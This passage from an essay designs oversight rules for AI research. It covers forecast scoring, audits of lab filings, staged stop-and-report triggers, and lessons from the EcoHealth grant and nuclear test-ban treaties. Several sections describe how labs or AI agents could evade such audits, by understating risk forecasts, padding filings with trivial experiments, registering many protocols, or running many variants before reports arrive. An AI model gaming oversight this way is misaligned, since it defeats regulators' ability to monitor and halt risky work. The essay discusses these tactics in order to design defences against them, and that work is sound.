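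Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, examined 176 trials that lacked proper advance registration. Of these, 146 had registered late, by a median of 193 days. When the journal asked whether registration had been prospective, 60 of the 72 authors who replied incorrectly said yes, though some may have misunderstood the question. Most of the 176 trials were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the registration rule. A single national authority would be harder to get around than a group of journals, though a lab could still move its experiments to another country.

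Many researchers also fail to report what they found. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results on file for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them, and in March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA's website shows none in the past five years (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). The agency does send formal letters, most recently to two companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Reporting has been worse so far on Europe's newer registry. Of the first 234 drug trials due to report there, 116 did so on time, 20 reported late and 98 published no real results (Bruckner, *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*).

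Legal duties seem to help, even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results in the registry for 46% of its trials, and compared this with 77% for trials under a federal reporting mandate. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as staff time for paperwork.

### Departures from the plan

A filing is of little use if researchers depart from it without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first psychology studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Of 27 studies with a usable plan, two followed it completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the researchers hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data. Many departures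 were small, and some may have improved the research.

In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies. In between 29% and 37% of studies, the published primary outcome, the main result the study was designed to measure, differed from the registered one. The review couldn't separate disclosed mismatches from undisclosed ones.

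Few people check whether a study followed its preregistration. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a review of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered papers with open peer-review records, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration. A regulator could do much better by using software to automatically compare the registered code with the code that ran.

Preregistration appears to change what researchers report, even when they follow their plans loosely. Vaccaro cites several studies in which preregistered research showed smaller effects and more null results than other research. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from scientists who would have liked larger effects, and nobody has tested registration on researchers who could go to prison for finding an effect.

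### Trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried pre-registration mostly to improve publishing. They ran a small trial in computer vision in 2019. The NeurIPS conference then hosted a pilot in 2020, described in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, and another workshop in 2021. Authors submitted a protocol, and reviewers judged the argument and experimental design before anyone ran the experiment. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drafted registration questions for several kinds of NLP study.

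*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require pre-registration and argues that they should. It also cites a survey in which researchers who had tried pre-registration said it could add stress and lengthen projects but recommended it overall.

Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt the benefit of registering an AI experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report only one. For an effect-based rule, the time spent filing matters more than either side of that debate suggests. If a filing takes ten minutes and the experiment takes 30 seconds, researchers will file late or not at all, so the lab's own software would have to generate most of the document.

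### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. It is *proper* if the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

The researcher filed 20% and her experiment crossed the threshold, so her score is (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Without a crossing it would have been 0.20² = 0.04. Before the run, if she really believed 20%, her expected score was

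0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.16

If she had believed 20% but filed 2% to avoid attention, it would have been

0.20 × 0.98² + 0.80 × 0.02² ≈ 0.19

Filing a false number worsens her expected score by the square of the difference between that number and her belief, here 0.18², or about 0.03. For rare events, this penalty is too small to matter. A researcher who believes the probability is 3% but files 0.2% worsens her expected score by less than 0.001.

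The logarithmic score, another proper rule, suits rare events better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the penalty for a crossing is 3.5 points if she filed 3% and 6.2 points if she filed 0.2%. The corresponding Brier scores, 0.94 and 0.996, are almost the same. The penalty for a crossing filed at 0% would be infinite, so the authority should set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%.

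Either rule rewards honesty only if nothing else depends on the number. If a 3% forecast means a 90-day wait and a 0.2% forecast means starting today, a slightly worse score won't deter many people from understating the risk. The authority therefore has to attach consequences to the score. It could withdraw a lab's right to start low-risk experiments without review, or correct the lab's forecasts itself. If a lab's experiments have crossed the limit three times as often as forecast, the authority could treat its next 1% forecast as 3%.

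### Auditing a year of filings

The simplest audit adds up the forecasts and compares the total with the number of crossings. In the running portfolio, a lab files 900 routine experiments a year and forecasts a 0.2% chance of a crossing for each, so the expected total is 1.8 crossings a year. If the forecasts are right and the experiments are independent, seven or more crossings would occur by chance in about 0.3% of years. An authority could reasonably investigate any lab that reaches seven.

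The same alarm often misses forecasts that a lab has deliberately set low. The table is based on a hypothetical lab that hides riskier work by giving it the same 0.2% forecast as its other work.

| What the lab files at 0.2% | Expected crossings | Chance of seven or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 900 routine experiments, forecast correctly | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| 900 experiments with a true rate of 0.4% | 3.6 | 7% |
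| 900 routine and 90 promising experiments | 4.5 | 17% |
| 900 routine and 10 bold experiments | 7.3 | 64% |

Pooling several years of results improves detection only slowly. A lab with a true rate of 0.4% would have 18 crossings on average over five years, instead of the forecast 9. An alarm set at 19 crossings, which has about the same false-alarm rate as before, would go off for this lab about 44% of the time.

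The authority can detect low forecasts much sooner by comparing measured gains with predicted gains, because every result then provides evidence, including those far below the threshold. For the 90 promising experiments, the honest best estimate is about 1.04. To report a 0.2% chance of a crossing instead of 3%, with the same standard deviation of 0.10, the lab would have to file an estimate of about 0.94. Its measured gains would then average about 10% above its predictions. Across 90 experiments, chance alone would rarely move that average by more than 2%. A 10% gap would raise serious suspicion after only nine experiments.

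The lab could instead keep the estimate of 1.04 and claim a smaller error, of about 0.065. Its results would then be more scattered than it had predicted, and the authority could measure that too.

Neither test proves intent, because honest forecasts can also be too low for a whole year, for instance if new methods scale better than their pilots suggested or AI agents get better at choosing ideas. The authority should check whether other labs' forecasts were too low in the same months. It should also expect false alarms, since among 100 honest labs with portfolios like this one, at least one would reach seven crossings in nearly one year out of four.

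The audit can't settle an individual case. An honest 0.2% forecast will sometimes precede a crossing, so the crossing alone doesn't show whether the forecast was dishonest. The optimizer's 20% is equally hard to judge from one result. A court would have to look at the pilot and the reasoning in the filing.

A small laboratory's predictions are almost as difficult to check. If a lab files 20 experiments a year and correctly gives each a 0.2% chance of crossing the limit, it has about a 4% chance of at least one crossing that year. If the true chance were 3% per experiment, the lab would still have no crossings in more than half of all years. Comparing predicted and measured gains would help, but with only a few filings the authority would still miss moderate understatement. It could pool results from similar small labs to estimate base rates, but it couldn't use the pooled rate to identify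 a dishonest lab.

### Vague, missing and excessive filings

The audit fails if filings contain too little to check. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 38 plans they collected. Seven lacked basic details such as a sample size or statistical analysis, and for the other four they couldn't establish which document was the final plan. In the European drug registry, Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that left out primary outcomes, the number of participants or both. Bruckner concluded that researchers could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never looked inside. A form with required numerical fields would prevent the worst of this, since it could reject a forecast such as "modest improvement" before the experiment starts.

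Missing results are more dangerous because a lab can choose which ones to leave out. A lab with eight crossings that reports only three would pass the audit easily. The authority could count each overdue result as a crossing, which would give labs a strong reason to report the harmless ones. It could also refuse new filings until the old results arrive.

An AI agent could register 1,000 slightly different protocols for one idea and later point to whichever fits the result. Issuing one number per run and requiring the lab to account for unused filings would limit this.

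Agents could also pad the record with pointless experiments that have no chance of crossing. Suppose a lab adds 9,000 of these and files each at 0.2%, bringing its total to 9,900 filings. The expected number of crossings would rise to 19.8, so a dozen actual crossings would attract no attention. The authority can respond by auditing each type of experiment separately and by also treating far fewer crossings than expected as a warning sign.

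### Exploration and unexpected results

Some research has no protocol to register. A researcher may change a setting, look at the loss curve and decide what to try next, perhaps 50 times in an afternoon. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) considers standard pre-registration probably impractical because model development is exploratory by nature. Vaccaro's template lets researchers label such work as exploratory, so that readers treat the findings with more caution. This solves a problem of scientific credibility, but it doesn't limit the effects of the research, because a gain of 1.3 is just as useful to a developer whether or not anyone planned it.

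For exploratory work, a drafter could let researchers submit one filing for a whole session. The filing would include limits like those in a permit for a research programme and a forecast of the chance that any attempt crosses the threshold. The software could log each attempt automatically. Sessions are probably harder to forecast than single experiments, and the authority would need to audit session forecasts separately.

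A large gain can also turn up in a run that someone registered for another purpose. Suppose a researcher is testing a way to prevent training from crashing. She files a prediction about the number of crashes, then notices that the model reached its target loss with 25% less compute, a 1.33-fold gain in efficiency. Her filing contains no forecast of the gain, so it can't show whether she had reason to expect one. Every filing for a training experiment should therefore include the chance that the gain will cross the limit, even if the run's purpose is unrelated to efficiency.

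The researcher might also want to check whether the result is real. Vaccaro recommends following up a surprising finding with a separate preregistered experiment. But under an effect-based rule, the researcher would now have to estimate a much higher chance of crossing the limit than before, perhaps above 50%, so the rule could prohibit a follow-up that is good scientific practice.

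## Working up in stages, and stopping when the threshold is crossed

Under a staged rule, the researcher with the new optimizer follows her pilot at 10¹⁹ FLOP with a run at 10²⁰ before the full run at 10²¹. She compares the gain with a level fixed in advance. If the gain is below that level, she continues. Otherwise she stops until someone has reviewed the work.

Each stage replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. Her pilot suggested a gain of 1.15, and extrapolating over a hundredfold increase in compute left an error of about 0.10 in the log gain. Suppose extrapolating over a tenfold increase leaves half that error. If the gain at 10²⁰ is again 1.15, the chance of a crossing at 10²¹ falls from 20% to 5%. If it is 1.22, the chance rises to 31%, and she finds this out before training the full model. Together, the small runs use 11% as much compute as the full one, although she also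 has to run the reference method at each scale.

A drafter can calculate the level at which work should stop from the size of the steps. In the earlier scaling example, the gain grew by a factor of 1.26 over a hundredfold increase in compute, or about 1.12 for each tenfold step. To keep such a method below 1.25 at the next stage, researchers would have to stop once the gain reached 1.25 ÷ 1.12, or about 1.11. With steps of about threefold, the gain grows by a factor of only 1.06 per step, so the stopping level can rise to 1.18.

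### Small steps at Los Alamos

*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how weapons scientists at Los Alamos worked up to a physical limit in this way because they couldn't calculate where they stood relative to it. The United States suspended nuclear tests in October 1958. The following June, two Los Alamos scientists warned that several weapons in or about to enter the stockpile might release nuclear energy if an accident set off their chemical explosive at a single point. The computers of the time couldn't settle the question, and a full nuclear test would have broken the moratorium.

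Los Alamos proposed to start with too little fissile material for any nuclear reaction to occur, then add more in small steps until a chain reaction began to multiply. President Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The first took place on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed by 11 February, each based on the result of the one before. The laboratory carried out 35 in all. The largest released the equivalent of 0.4 pounds of high explosive, roughly ten times as much as any other.

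Prediction alone had been unreliable in this field. Cochran and Paine report in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1995) that some American safety tests exceeded a four-pound safety criterion by tens or hundreds of tons. The Los Alamos team stayed under its cap because it could change the amount of fissile material gradually and measure the effect each time. It also worked quickly, running about one experiment every four days in the first series, because the President had approved the cap rather than each shot.

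An AI lab can increase compute just as gradually, and an authority could approve a whole series of runs at once. But a small training run can produce the kind of method that an effect-based rule prohibits, whereas a test ban isn't meant to prevent a tiny nuclear release.

### When the pilot is already the discovery

If the optimizer shows a gain of 1.3 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the pilot counts as a violation, the researcher has broken the law by taking a precaution meant to help her comply.

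A drafter could permit every experiment below a compute limit, whatever the results. The running rule already does something like this, because it applies only at a specified, larger scale. Researchers would know in advance that their pilots were legal, but they could still discover a great deal below the limit. By Barnett's figures, a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per project would have allowed all the training runs in the paper that introduced the transformer.

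Governments have argued over a zone of this kind for nuclear tests. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the Carter administration decided that a test ban should allow experiments that released energy equivalent to up to 100 pounds of explosive. Cochran and Paine report that by 1995 the United States was proposing a limit of four pounds, while Russia and France wanted to allow tests of 10 to 200 tons. The treaty that countries signed the next year does not specify a permitted yield.

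Cochran and Paine opposed any permitted zone, partly because a country could use it to develop warhead designs and keep them ready for full tests if the ban collapsed. Thorn and Westervelt thought the small experiments contributed almost nothing to new boosted weapons, in which a thermonuclear reaction increases the fission yield, because that reaction starts only after considerable fission. Cochran and Paine's concern applies more strongly to AI. Labs could collect promising methods below the compute limit and scale them up later, and many methods have no physical threshold like the one in boosting to limit what small experiments can contribute.

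The alternative is to set a trigger below the prohibited level. The limit could stay at 1.25, but researchers would have to stop and report at 1.15. They could lawfully reach the trigger but would need permission to continue. The table shows estimates of how many experiments in the running portfolio would have to stop, assuming that gains vary around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.10 in logs and don't change with scale.

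| Trigger | Experiments stopped a year | Stopped although they would have stayed below 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 19 | 9 |
| 1.15 | 40 | 30 |
| 1.11 | 72 | 62 |

A trigger of 1.15 therefore interrupts about three harmless experiments for every crossing. That seems acceptable if reviews are quick, but much less so if each takes 90 days.

A lower trigger gives no early warning of a method that shows 1.4 in its first pilot, because there was no earlier stage at which to stop. The most workable rule is probably that no result from work below the compute limit is a violation, but a researcher who reaches the trigger must still stop and report. The law would then punish her only for hiding the result or carrying on.

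### The condition in the EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance, the New York nonprofit with the coronavirus grant, was under a stop-and-report duty of this kind. The arrangement went badly, and it is probably the clearest test so far of a numerical effect threshold in research.

Starting in 2014, NIH paid EcoHealth to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth's partner, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, built chimeric viruses by combining the backbone of one bat virus, WIV1, with the spike proteins of others. A virologist can't add a new spike in small increments, so a chimera may already be far past a limit when it is first measured.

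In May 2016, NIH staff noticed that the planned experiments might fall under a federal funding pause on work reasonably anticipated to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, argued that the pause didn't apply and offered a safeguard. If a chimera grew more than ten times (one log) better than the original virus, the team would stop and tell NIH. The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021) reports that NIH put strikingly similar wording into the grant. A minority staff report by House Oversight Democrats says that the virologist Ralph Baric had first proposed the rule for a grant of his own.

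*An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities* (2024), a majority staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, quotes the condition from NIH's letter of July 2016. If any chimera showed growth "greater than 1 log over the parental backbone strain", Daszak had to stop all experiments with these viruses immediately and send the data to two NIH officials and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

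The promise to stop seems to have reassured the reviewers. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, quotes one reviewer who thought Daszak had "all the right stoppages in place". NIH concluded that the pause didn't cover the work. The Wuhan institute had already built two of the chimeras in September 2015, without telling NIH first.

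### The mouse results

The Wuhan researchers infected mice that carried the human receptor for these viruses. EcoHealth's report on the fourth year of the grant, submitted in April 2018, included a graph of the amount of virus in the lungs on days 2, 4, 6 and 8. House Oversight Democrats read the graph as showing a more than tenfold difference between the chimeras and WIV1 on days 2, 4 and 6 that had disappeared by day 8. The peak difference was far above the limit, and PolitiFact puts the chimeras' viral load at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of WIV1.

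The fifth-year report also recorded that five of seven mice infected with WIV1 survived, compared with two of eight infected with one of the chimeras. NIH concluded from this report that growth had exceeded one log and that EcoHealth should have notified it immediately. NIH (2021) told Congress that the viruses studied under the grant were genetically too distant to have become SARS-CoV-2, so the experiments did not cause the COVID-19 pandemic.

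### What counted as growth, and when

In a letter of October 2021 and in later testimony, Daszak argued that the results had never triggered the condition because the team had measured genome copies, which include dead virus, and not titre, which measures infectious virus. The condition mentioned neither measurement. House Oversight Democrats replied that genome copies were the only measurement EcoHealth had given NIH, and that Daszak's view would let a grantee avoid a limit by choosing an unreliable measurement.

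Daszak also said that the difference was temporary, because the viruses had reached similar levels by the end. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist quoted by The Intercept, dismissed this argument, saying that all viral growth eventually levels off. Baric testified that he would have stopped the experiment at once and told NIH. But the NIH programme officer, who had co-signed the letter setting the condition, agreed with Daszak that a temporary difference didn't count. As far as the officer could recall, neither side had thought at the time that the fourth-year results broke the rule.

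The critics' reading fits the plain wording better. The condition required only that a chimera "show evidence" of enhanced growth, with no exception for growth that later levelled off. But an official who had signed the rule and a scientist who had to obey it both read it another way, so the wording was inadequate.

Third, EcoHealth argued that the experiment used too few mice to be statistically significant. Baric expected the survival figures to pass a significance test. But under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a difference at least as large as five out of seven against two out of eight would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, so EcoHealth had a point about deaths. However, the condition concerned growth and didn't require significance. House Oversight Democrats sensibly suggest that if an experiment is too small to give a significant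 result, both sides should agree beforehand on what will count.

Finally, Daszak maintained that the fourth-year and fifth-year reports described the same experiment. If so, EcoHealth had disclosed it in April 2018 and had not continued the work afterwards. He also pointed out that nobody at NIH had asked about the results. But both congressional reports conclude that there were probably two experiments. The fifth-year report said that the team "continued with in vivo infection experiments", and its weight-loss graph covered 14 days instead of six. Daszak's only source was the Wuhan institute, which told him after the pandemic began that there was one experiment.

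Laboratory notebooks might have settled this. In January 2022, NIH repeated an earlier request for the notebooks and electronic files behind both sets of results (NIH, 2022). EcoHealth had no copies, and the Wuhan institute never supplied them.

### A late report that nobody chased

EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due at the end of September 2019 and reached NIH on 3 August 2021. EcoHealth said NIH's online system had locked it out in July 2019 and nobody had replied when its staff contacted the agency. NIH's investigators found that three wrong passwords had blocked one way of logging in, but someone from EcoHealth had logged in another way the same day. They found no record of a call to the help desk or an email about the problem. Neither congressional report accepted EcoHealth's account, partly because Daszak had written to colleagues in September 2019 that he still had to finish and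 send the report.

NIH's conduct was also poor. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that officials should have followed up within 30 days of the missed deadline, but found no evidence that they had asked for the report before July 2021. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual progress report isn't "immediate notification", but found no evidence that NIH had clearly defined how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it. NIH staff later told Congress that they understood "immediate" to mean one or two business days. The auditors did not judge the science themselves.

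There had been earlier signs that nobody was checking the limit closely. EcoHealth's third-year report showed how fast the chimeras grew but left out WIV1, so a reader couldn't tell whether they had exceeded its growth by a factor of ten. A paper the Wuhan researchers had already submitted contained the missing data, which showed no breach. NIH also changed the comparison in 2018. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the fifth-year terms set the limit at one log above the growth of "wild-type strains", meaning naturally occurring viruses, instead of the parental backbone.

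### The sanctions

NIH first acted against the grant for other reasons, terminating it in April 2020 amid concerns about the Wuhan institute's possible role in the pandemic. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH had given an invalid reason and no notice of the right to appeal. NIH reversed the termination in July and suspended the grant instead.

In August 2022, NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant because the institute had refused to provide records and its contract with EcoHealth lacked a required clause on access to them (NIH, 2022). NIH let EcoHealth resume work without the institute in April 2023. A year later, both congressional reports criticised EcoHealth. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic called for its debarment, which would make it ineligible for federal money. The Democrats were more cautious about the growth limit, saying the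 results "arguably" exceeded it, and stressed that nothing linked EcoHealth to the creation of SARS-CoV-2.

The health department, HHS, suspended EcoHealth's funding that month. Its reasons, reported in KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group*, included inadequate monitoring of virus growth, failure to tell NIH about the growth, and slow replies to requests. EcoHealth contested the decision and, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), proposed a settlement in September 2024, without success. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) announced in January 2025 that HHS had debarred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years. EcoHealth has since dissolved.

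The debarment was a severe penalty, but it came nearly seven years after the fourth-year report, much too late to influence the experiments. HHS based it on several failures, so the case also doesn't establish what the penalty would be for exceeding a numerical limit and reporting it promptly.

### A stop clause for a training run

A drafter can avoid most of these disputes by settling the details before the first run. The table compares the EcoHealth condition with a possible clause for the optimizer.

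| Detail | EcoHealth condition | Clause for the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "Growth", with no method named | Compute-equivalent gain, calculated from loss on a fixed set of text |
| Comparison | Parent strain, later wild-type strains | A tuned reference method, run at every stage |
| Time point | None | The end of each run at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP |
| Certainty | None | A best estimate of 1.15 or more, even if not statistically significant |
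| Reporter | Daszak, who relied on the Wuhan institute | A named person at the lab, with the data also sent automatically |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | 24 hours after the evaluation |
| Recipient | Two NIH officials and a biosafety committee | A named office that must reply within ten working days |
| What stops | All experiments with "these viruses" | Every run that uses the method, including those at contractors |

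The 24-hour deadline matches the halt-and-notify duty in the 2026 pathogen policy. A deadline for the recipient is just as important, since NIH had EcoHealth's fourth-year results for years without anyone there objecting.

The time point needs particular care in AI. A full run can last weeks, so the authority may want interim evaluations. But optimizers can swap rank as the learning rate falls, so the two sides could end up in the same argument as over the mouse lungs, with one pointing to a large early difference and the other to a small final one. To avoid this, the lab could copy the partly trained model at each check, quickly lower the learning rate on the copy and evaluate that, but it would have to do the same for the reference method. This uses extra compute, but both sides would then be comparing finished models.

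Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose a method's true gain is 1.10, the trigger is 1.15 and each evaluation has a random error of 0.02 in the log gain. A single check then has about a 1.3% chance of falsely reaching the trigger, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent checks is about 23%. The clause could let the lab repeat the evaluation once on the same saved model while training is paused. Without an agreed procedure, a lab that got an unwelcome result would be tempted to keep training and claim it was only confirming the result.

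Someone other than the researcher should see the data. In the EcoHealth case, results went from Wuhan to New York and then to NIH, and only the people who had done the experiment had the original records. For a training run, the evaluation software could send the readings for both methods to the authority and the lab at the same time. Contracts with outside labs should guarantee access to the logs and saved models. The authority could rerun a random sample of evaluations, which would take much less compute than repeating the training.

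The software could also block the next stage until the authority has received the previous stage's result. A missing report would then stop the work automatically, whereas EcoHealth's missing report went unnoticed or ignored for almost two years. If the result is below the trigger, the next stage could start at once, so most researchers would lose little time.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longstanding critic of this kind of research, told The Intercept that NIH had let EcoHealth write and grade its own homework. Letting EcoHealth propose the rule was less of a problem than letting it judge its own results. A researcher often knows best which measurement will reveal a dangerous result, so an authority should ask the researcher to propose a trigger for stopping. It should then test the wording on invented results, such as a tenfold difference that disappears by day 8 or a gain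 of 1.2 that shrinks to 1.1, and ask both sides whether work would have to stop.

AI agents would make the order of experiments harder to control. If an agent starts 50 variants of the optimizer together at 10²⁰ FLOP, all 50 may finish before anyone has read the first report. The Los Alamos team learned from each shot before firing the next. To keep that advantage, a permit would have to limit how many related runs an agent can have going at once, and pause all of them when one reaches the trigger.

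## Protecting researchers whose estimates were wrong in good faith

A stop clause sets out what a researcher must do when a gain turns out larger than she expected. She also needs protection from punishment if her estimate was wrong in good faith. A safe harbour provides this by setting conditions in advance under which the law treats her as compliant, even if her result exceeds the limit.

A recklessness standard already excuses many honest mistakes, but a researcher may not learn what a court regards as a substantial risk until trial. A safe harbour gives her, before she starts, a list of conditions to meet. It also lets a drafter be harsher with everyone else, for instance by fining any lab that crosses the limit without having met those conditions.

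### The parts of a safe harbour

A workable safe harbour probably needs five conditions:

- The researcher honestly believed that the experiment would stay below the limit.
- She had reasonable grounds for that belief, such as a pilot and a well-tuned reference method.
- She recorded the forecast and its grounds before the run.
- She stopped and reported promptly once she knew the result.
- The crossing was small enough, and her lab's crossings rare enough, for honest error to be a plausible explanation.

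Honest belief alone would protect a researcher who had no reason to worry only because she never ran a pilot. The forecast must be recorded in advance because any lab could otherwise write a modest one after seeing the results. Without a duty to correct a wrong estimate, a researcher could also keep using a method she had found by mistake. The last condition deals with labs that repeatedly claim to be surprised.

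A drafter who uses "honest belief" as the test also has to set a ceiling on the forecast risk. The researcher with the new optimizer thought her experiment would probably be lawful, but her own forecast put the chance of a crossing at 20%. With a ceiling of 5%, the safe harbour would cover the 990 routine and promising experiments in the running portfolio, including the 4.5 crossings expected among them. The researchers behind the ten bold experiments and the optimizer would need advance approval to be protected.

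If an AI agent plans the experiment, there may be no person who has formed a belief about the result. The simplest solution is to have a named person at the lab adopt the agent's forecast and sign it. The court can then ask whether that person had reasonable grounds for trusting the agent.

### One or two slight breaches a year

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a safe harbour of this kind for nuclear weapons tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974, prohibits underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). The limit was a political choice. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a negotiator's memoir, says that the delegation left the number to the two countries' leaders, and that the negotiator had expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

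Weapons designers couldn't predict the yields of nuclear tests exactly, so a country that aimed just below the treaty limit would sometimes exceed it. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974. It discussed the idea with the United States that autumn and again in 1976. In the final text, both countries promise to make every effort to comply. One or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

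The United States told the Soviet Union that it would review each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to get around the treaty. Without a reservation like this, a country could have planned two breaches every year and called them accidents.

The understanding covers most of the five conditions, but vaguely. It doesn't define "slight", and it gives neither side a way to find out what the other intended. The two countries had agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites, the location of each test after it took place and the yields of a few calibration tests. They had not agreed to declare planned yields, which would have been the best evidence of whether a breach was unintended. Even the agreed exchange was delayed, because neither country ratified the treaty for many years. Instead, each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit.

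### The accusations against the Soviet Union

American critics soon accused the Soviet Union of testing far above 150 kilotons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that Representative Robin Beard and others put the yield of a test on 14 September 1980 at between 320 and 640 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over the limit. That is more than two a year, and the excesses weren't slight, so the understanding would not have covered them.

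The government's own finding was more hesitant. A fact sheet published with President Reagan's January 1984 message to Congress on Soviet compliance called the evidence on nuclear testing ambiguous (Reagan Library, 1984). Officials could not reach a definitive conclusion but judged a number of tests a "likely violation". Reagan repeated the charge in a December 1985 report, which he quoted in a later message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987).

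The Americans were estimating Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of miles away. The usual estimate of the uncertainty was a factor of two, so a test of 150 kilotons could look like 75 or 300. There was also a systematic error, because analysts had worked out the relationship between yield and seismic signal mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that failing to allow properly for such differences had inflated estimates and led to incorrect claims of cheating.

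The Heritage Foundation answered this by comparing Soviet tests with one another. Analysts can do that even if they are unsure of the absolute yields, because waves from tests at the same site pass through the same rock. Soviet tests after 1978 looked about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. Either the later tests were at 300 kilotons or more, or the earlier ones were at 75 or less. The foundation did not find it credible that the Soviet Union would have tested at half the limit for almost three years.

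But something like this seems to have happened. The physicist Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, he recalls that an interagency committee split three to three on the accusation that year. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office thought a violation was likely, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Hafemeister says that Reagan broke the tie in favour of the accusation and that the correction for geology used that year was much too low. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet explosion on site, calculating its yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried beside the bomb. The United States dropped the charge in 1990.

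If the later tests were within the limit, then by the foundation's reasoning the earlier ones were at around half of it. The Soviet Union may have been leaving a safety margin, or it may just have been testing smaller weapons.

The two sides disagreed about whether any breach had occurred, so the understanding on mistakes, which dealt with slight, unintended breaches, did nothing to settle this dispute. Random error made the disagreement worse. Even with perfect calibration, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have appeared to exceed the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many American tests as Soviet ones appeared to exceed it. A research rule would likewise need an agreed measurement before a safe harbour could help much.

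Hafemeister also believes that politics influenced the 1987 finding, because an accusation of cheating relieved the pressure on Washington to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. An authority that decides whether a lab acted in good faith could have similar political motives, especially if the lab belongs to a rival country.

### Checks that depend on the planned yield

In June 1990 the two countries agreed on a new protocol with much stronger checks. According to FAS, the other side may inspect the site if the planned yield is above 35 kilotons. If it is above 50 kilotons, the other side may measure the yield both directly, with the cable method, and by seismic monitoring. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint measurements of 1988 with making ratification possible. The treaty came into force that December.

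A planned yield is a forecast, so a country could avoid the checks by declaring a lower one. The triggers are low enough to make this difficult. Suppose a designer's error in predicting the yield has a standard deviation of 0.10 in natural logs. A test honestly planned at 50 kilotons is then 11 standard deviations below the 150-kiloton limit and will essentially never exceed it. To carry out a 150-kiloton test without triggering the direct measurement, a country would have to understate its planned yield threefold, and it would still face seismic monitoring from abroad.

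An effect-based research rule has much less room below its limit for such triggers. With a limit of 1.25, a trigger at a third of the limit would be a predicted gain of about 0.42. Nobody plans an experiment expecting that result, because the new method would need more than twice as much compute as the old one. Even a trigger at a predicted gain of 1.0 would cover every experiment that a researcher expects to be an improvement. An AI authority would therefore do better to measure a random sample of experiments with low predicted gains and all those with predicted gains near the limit.

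### California's exemption for models expected to be harmless

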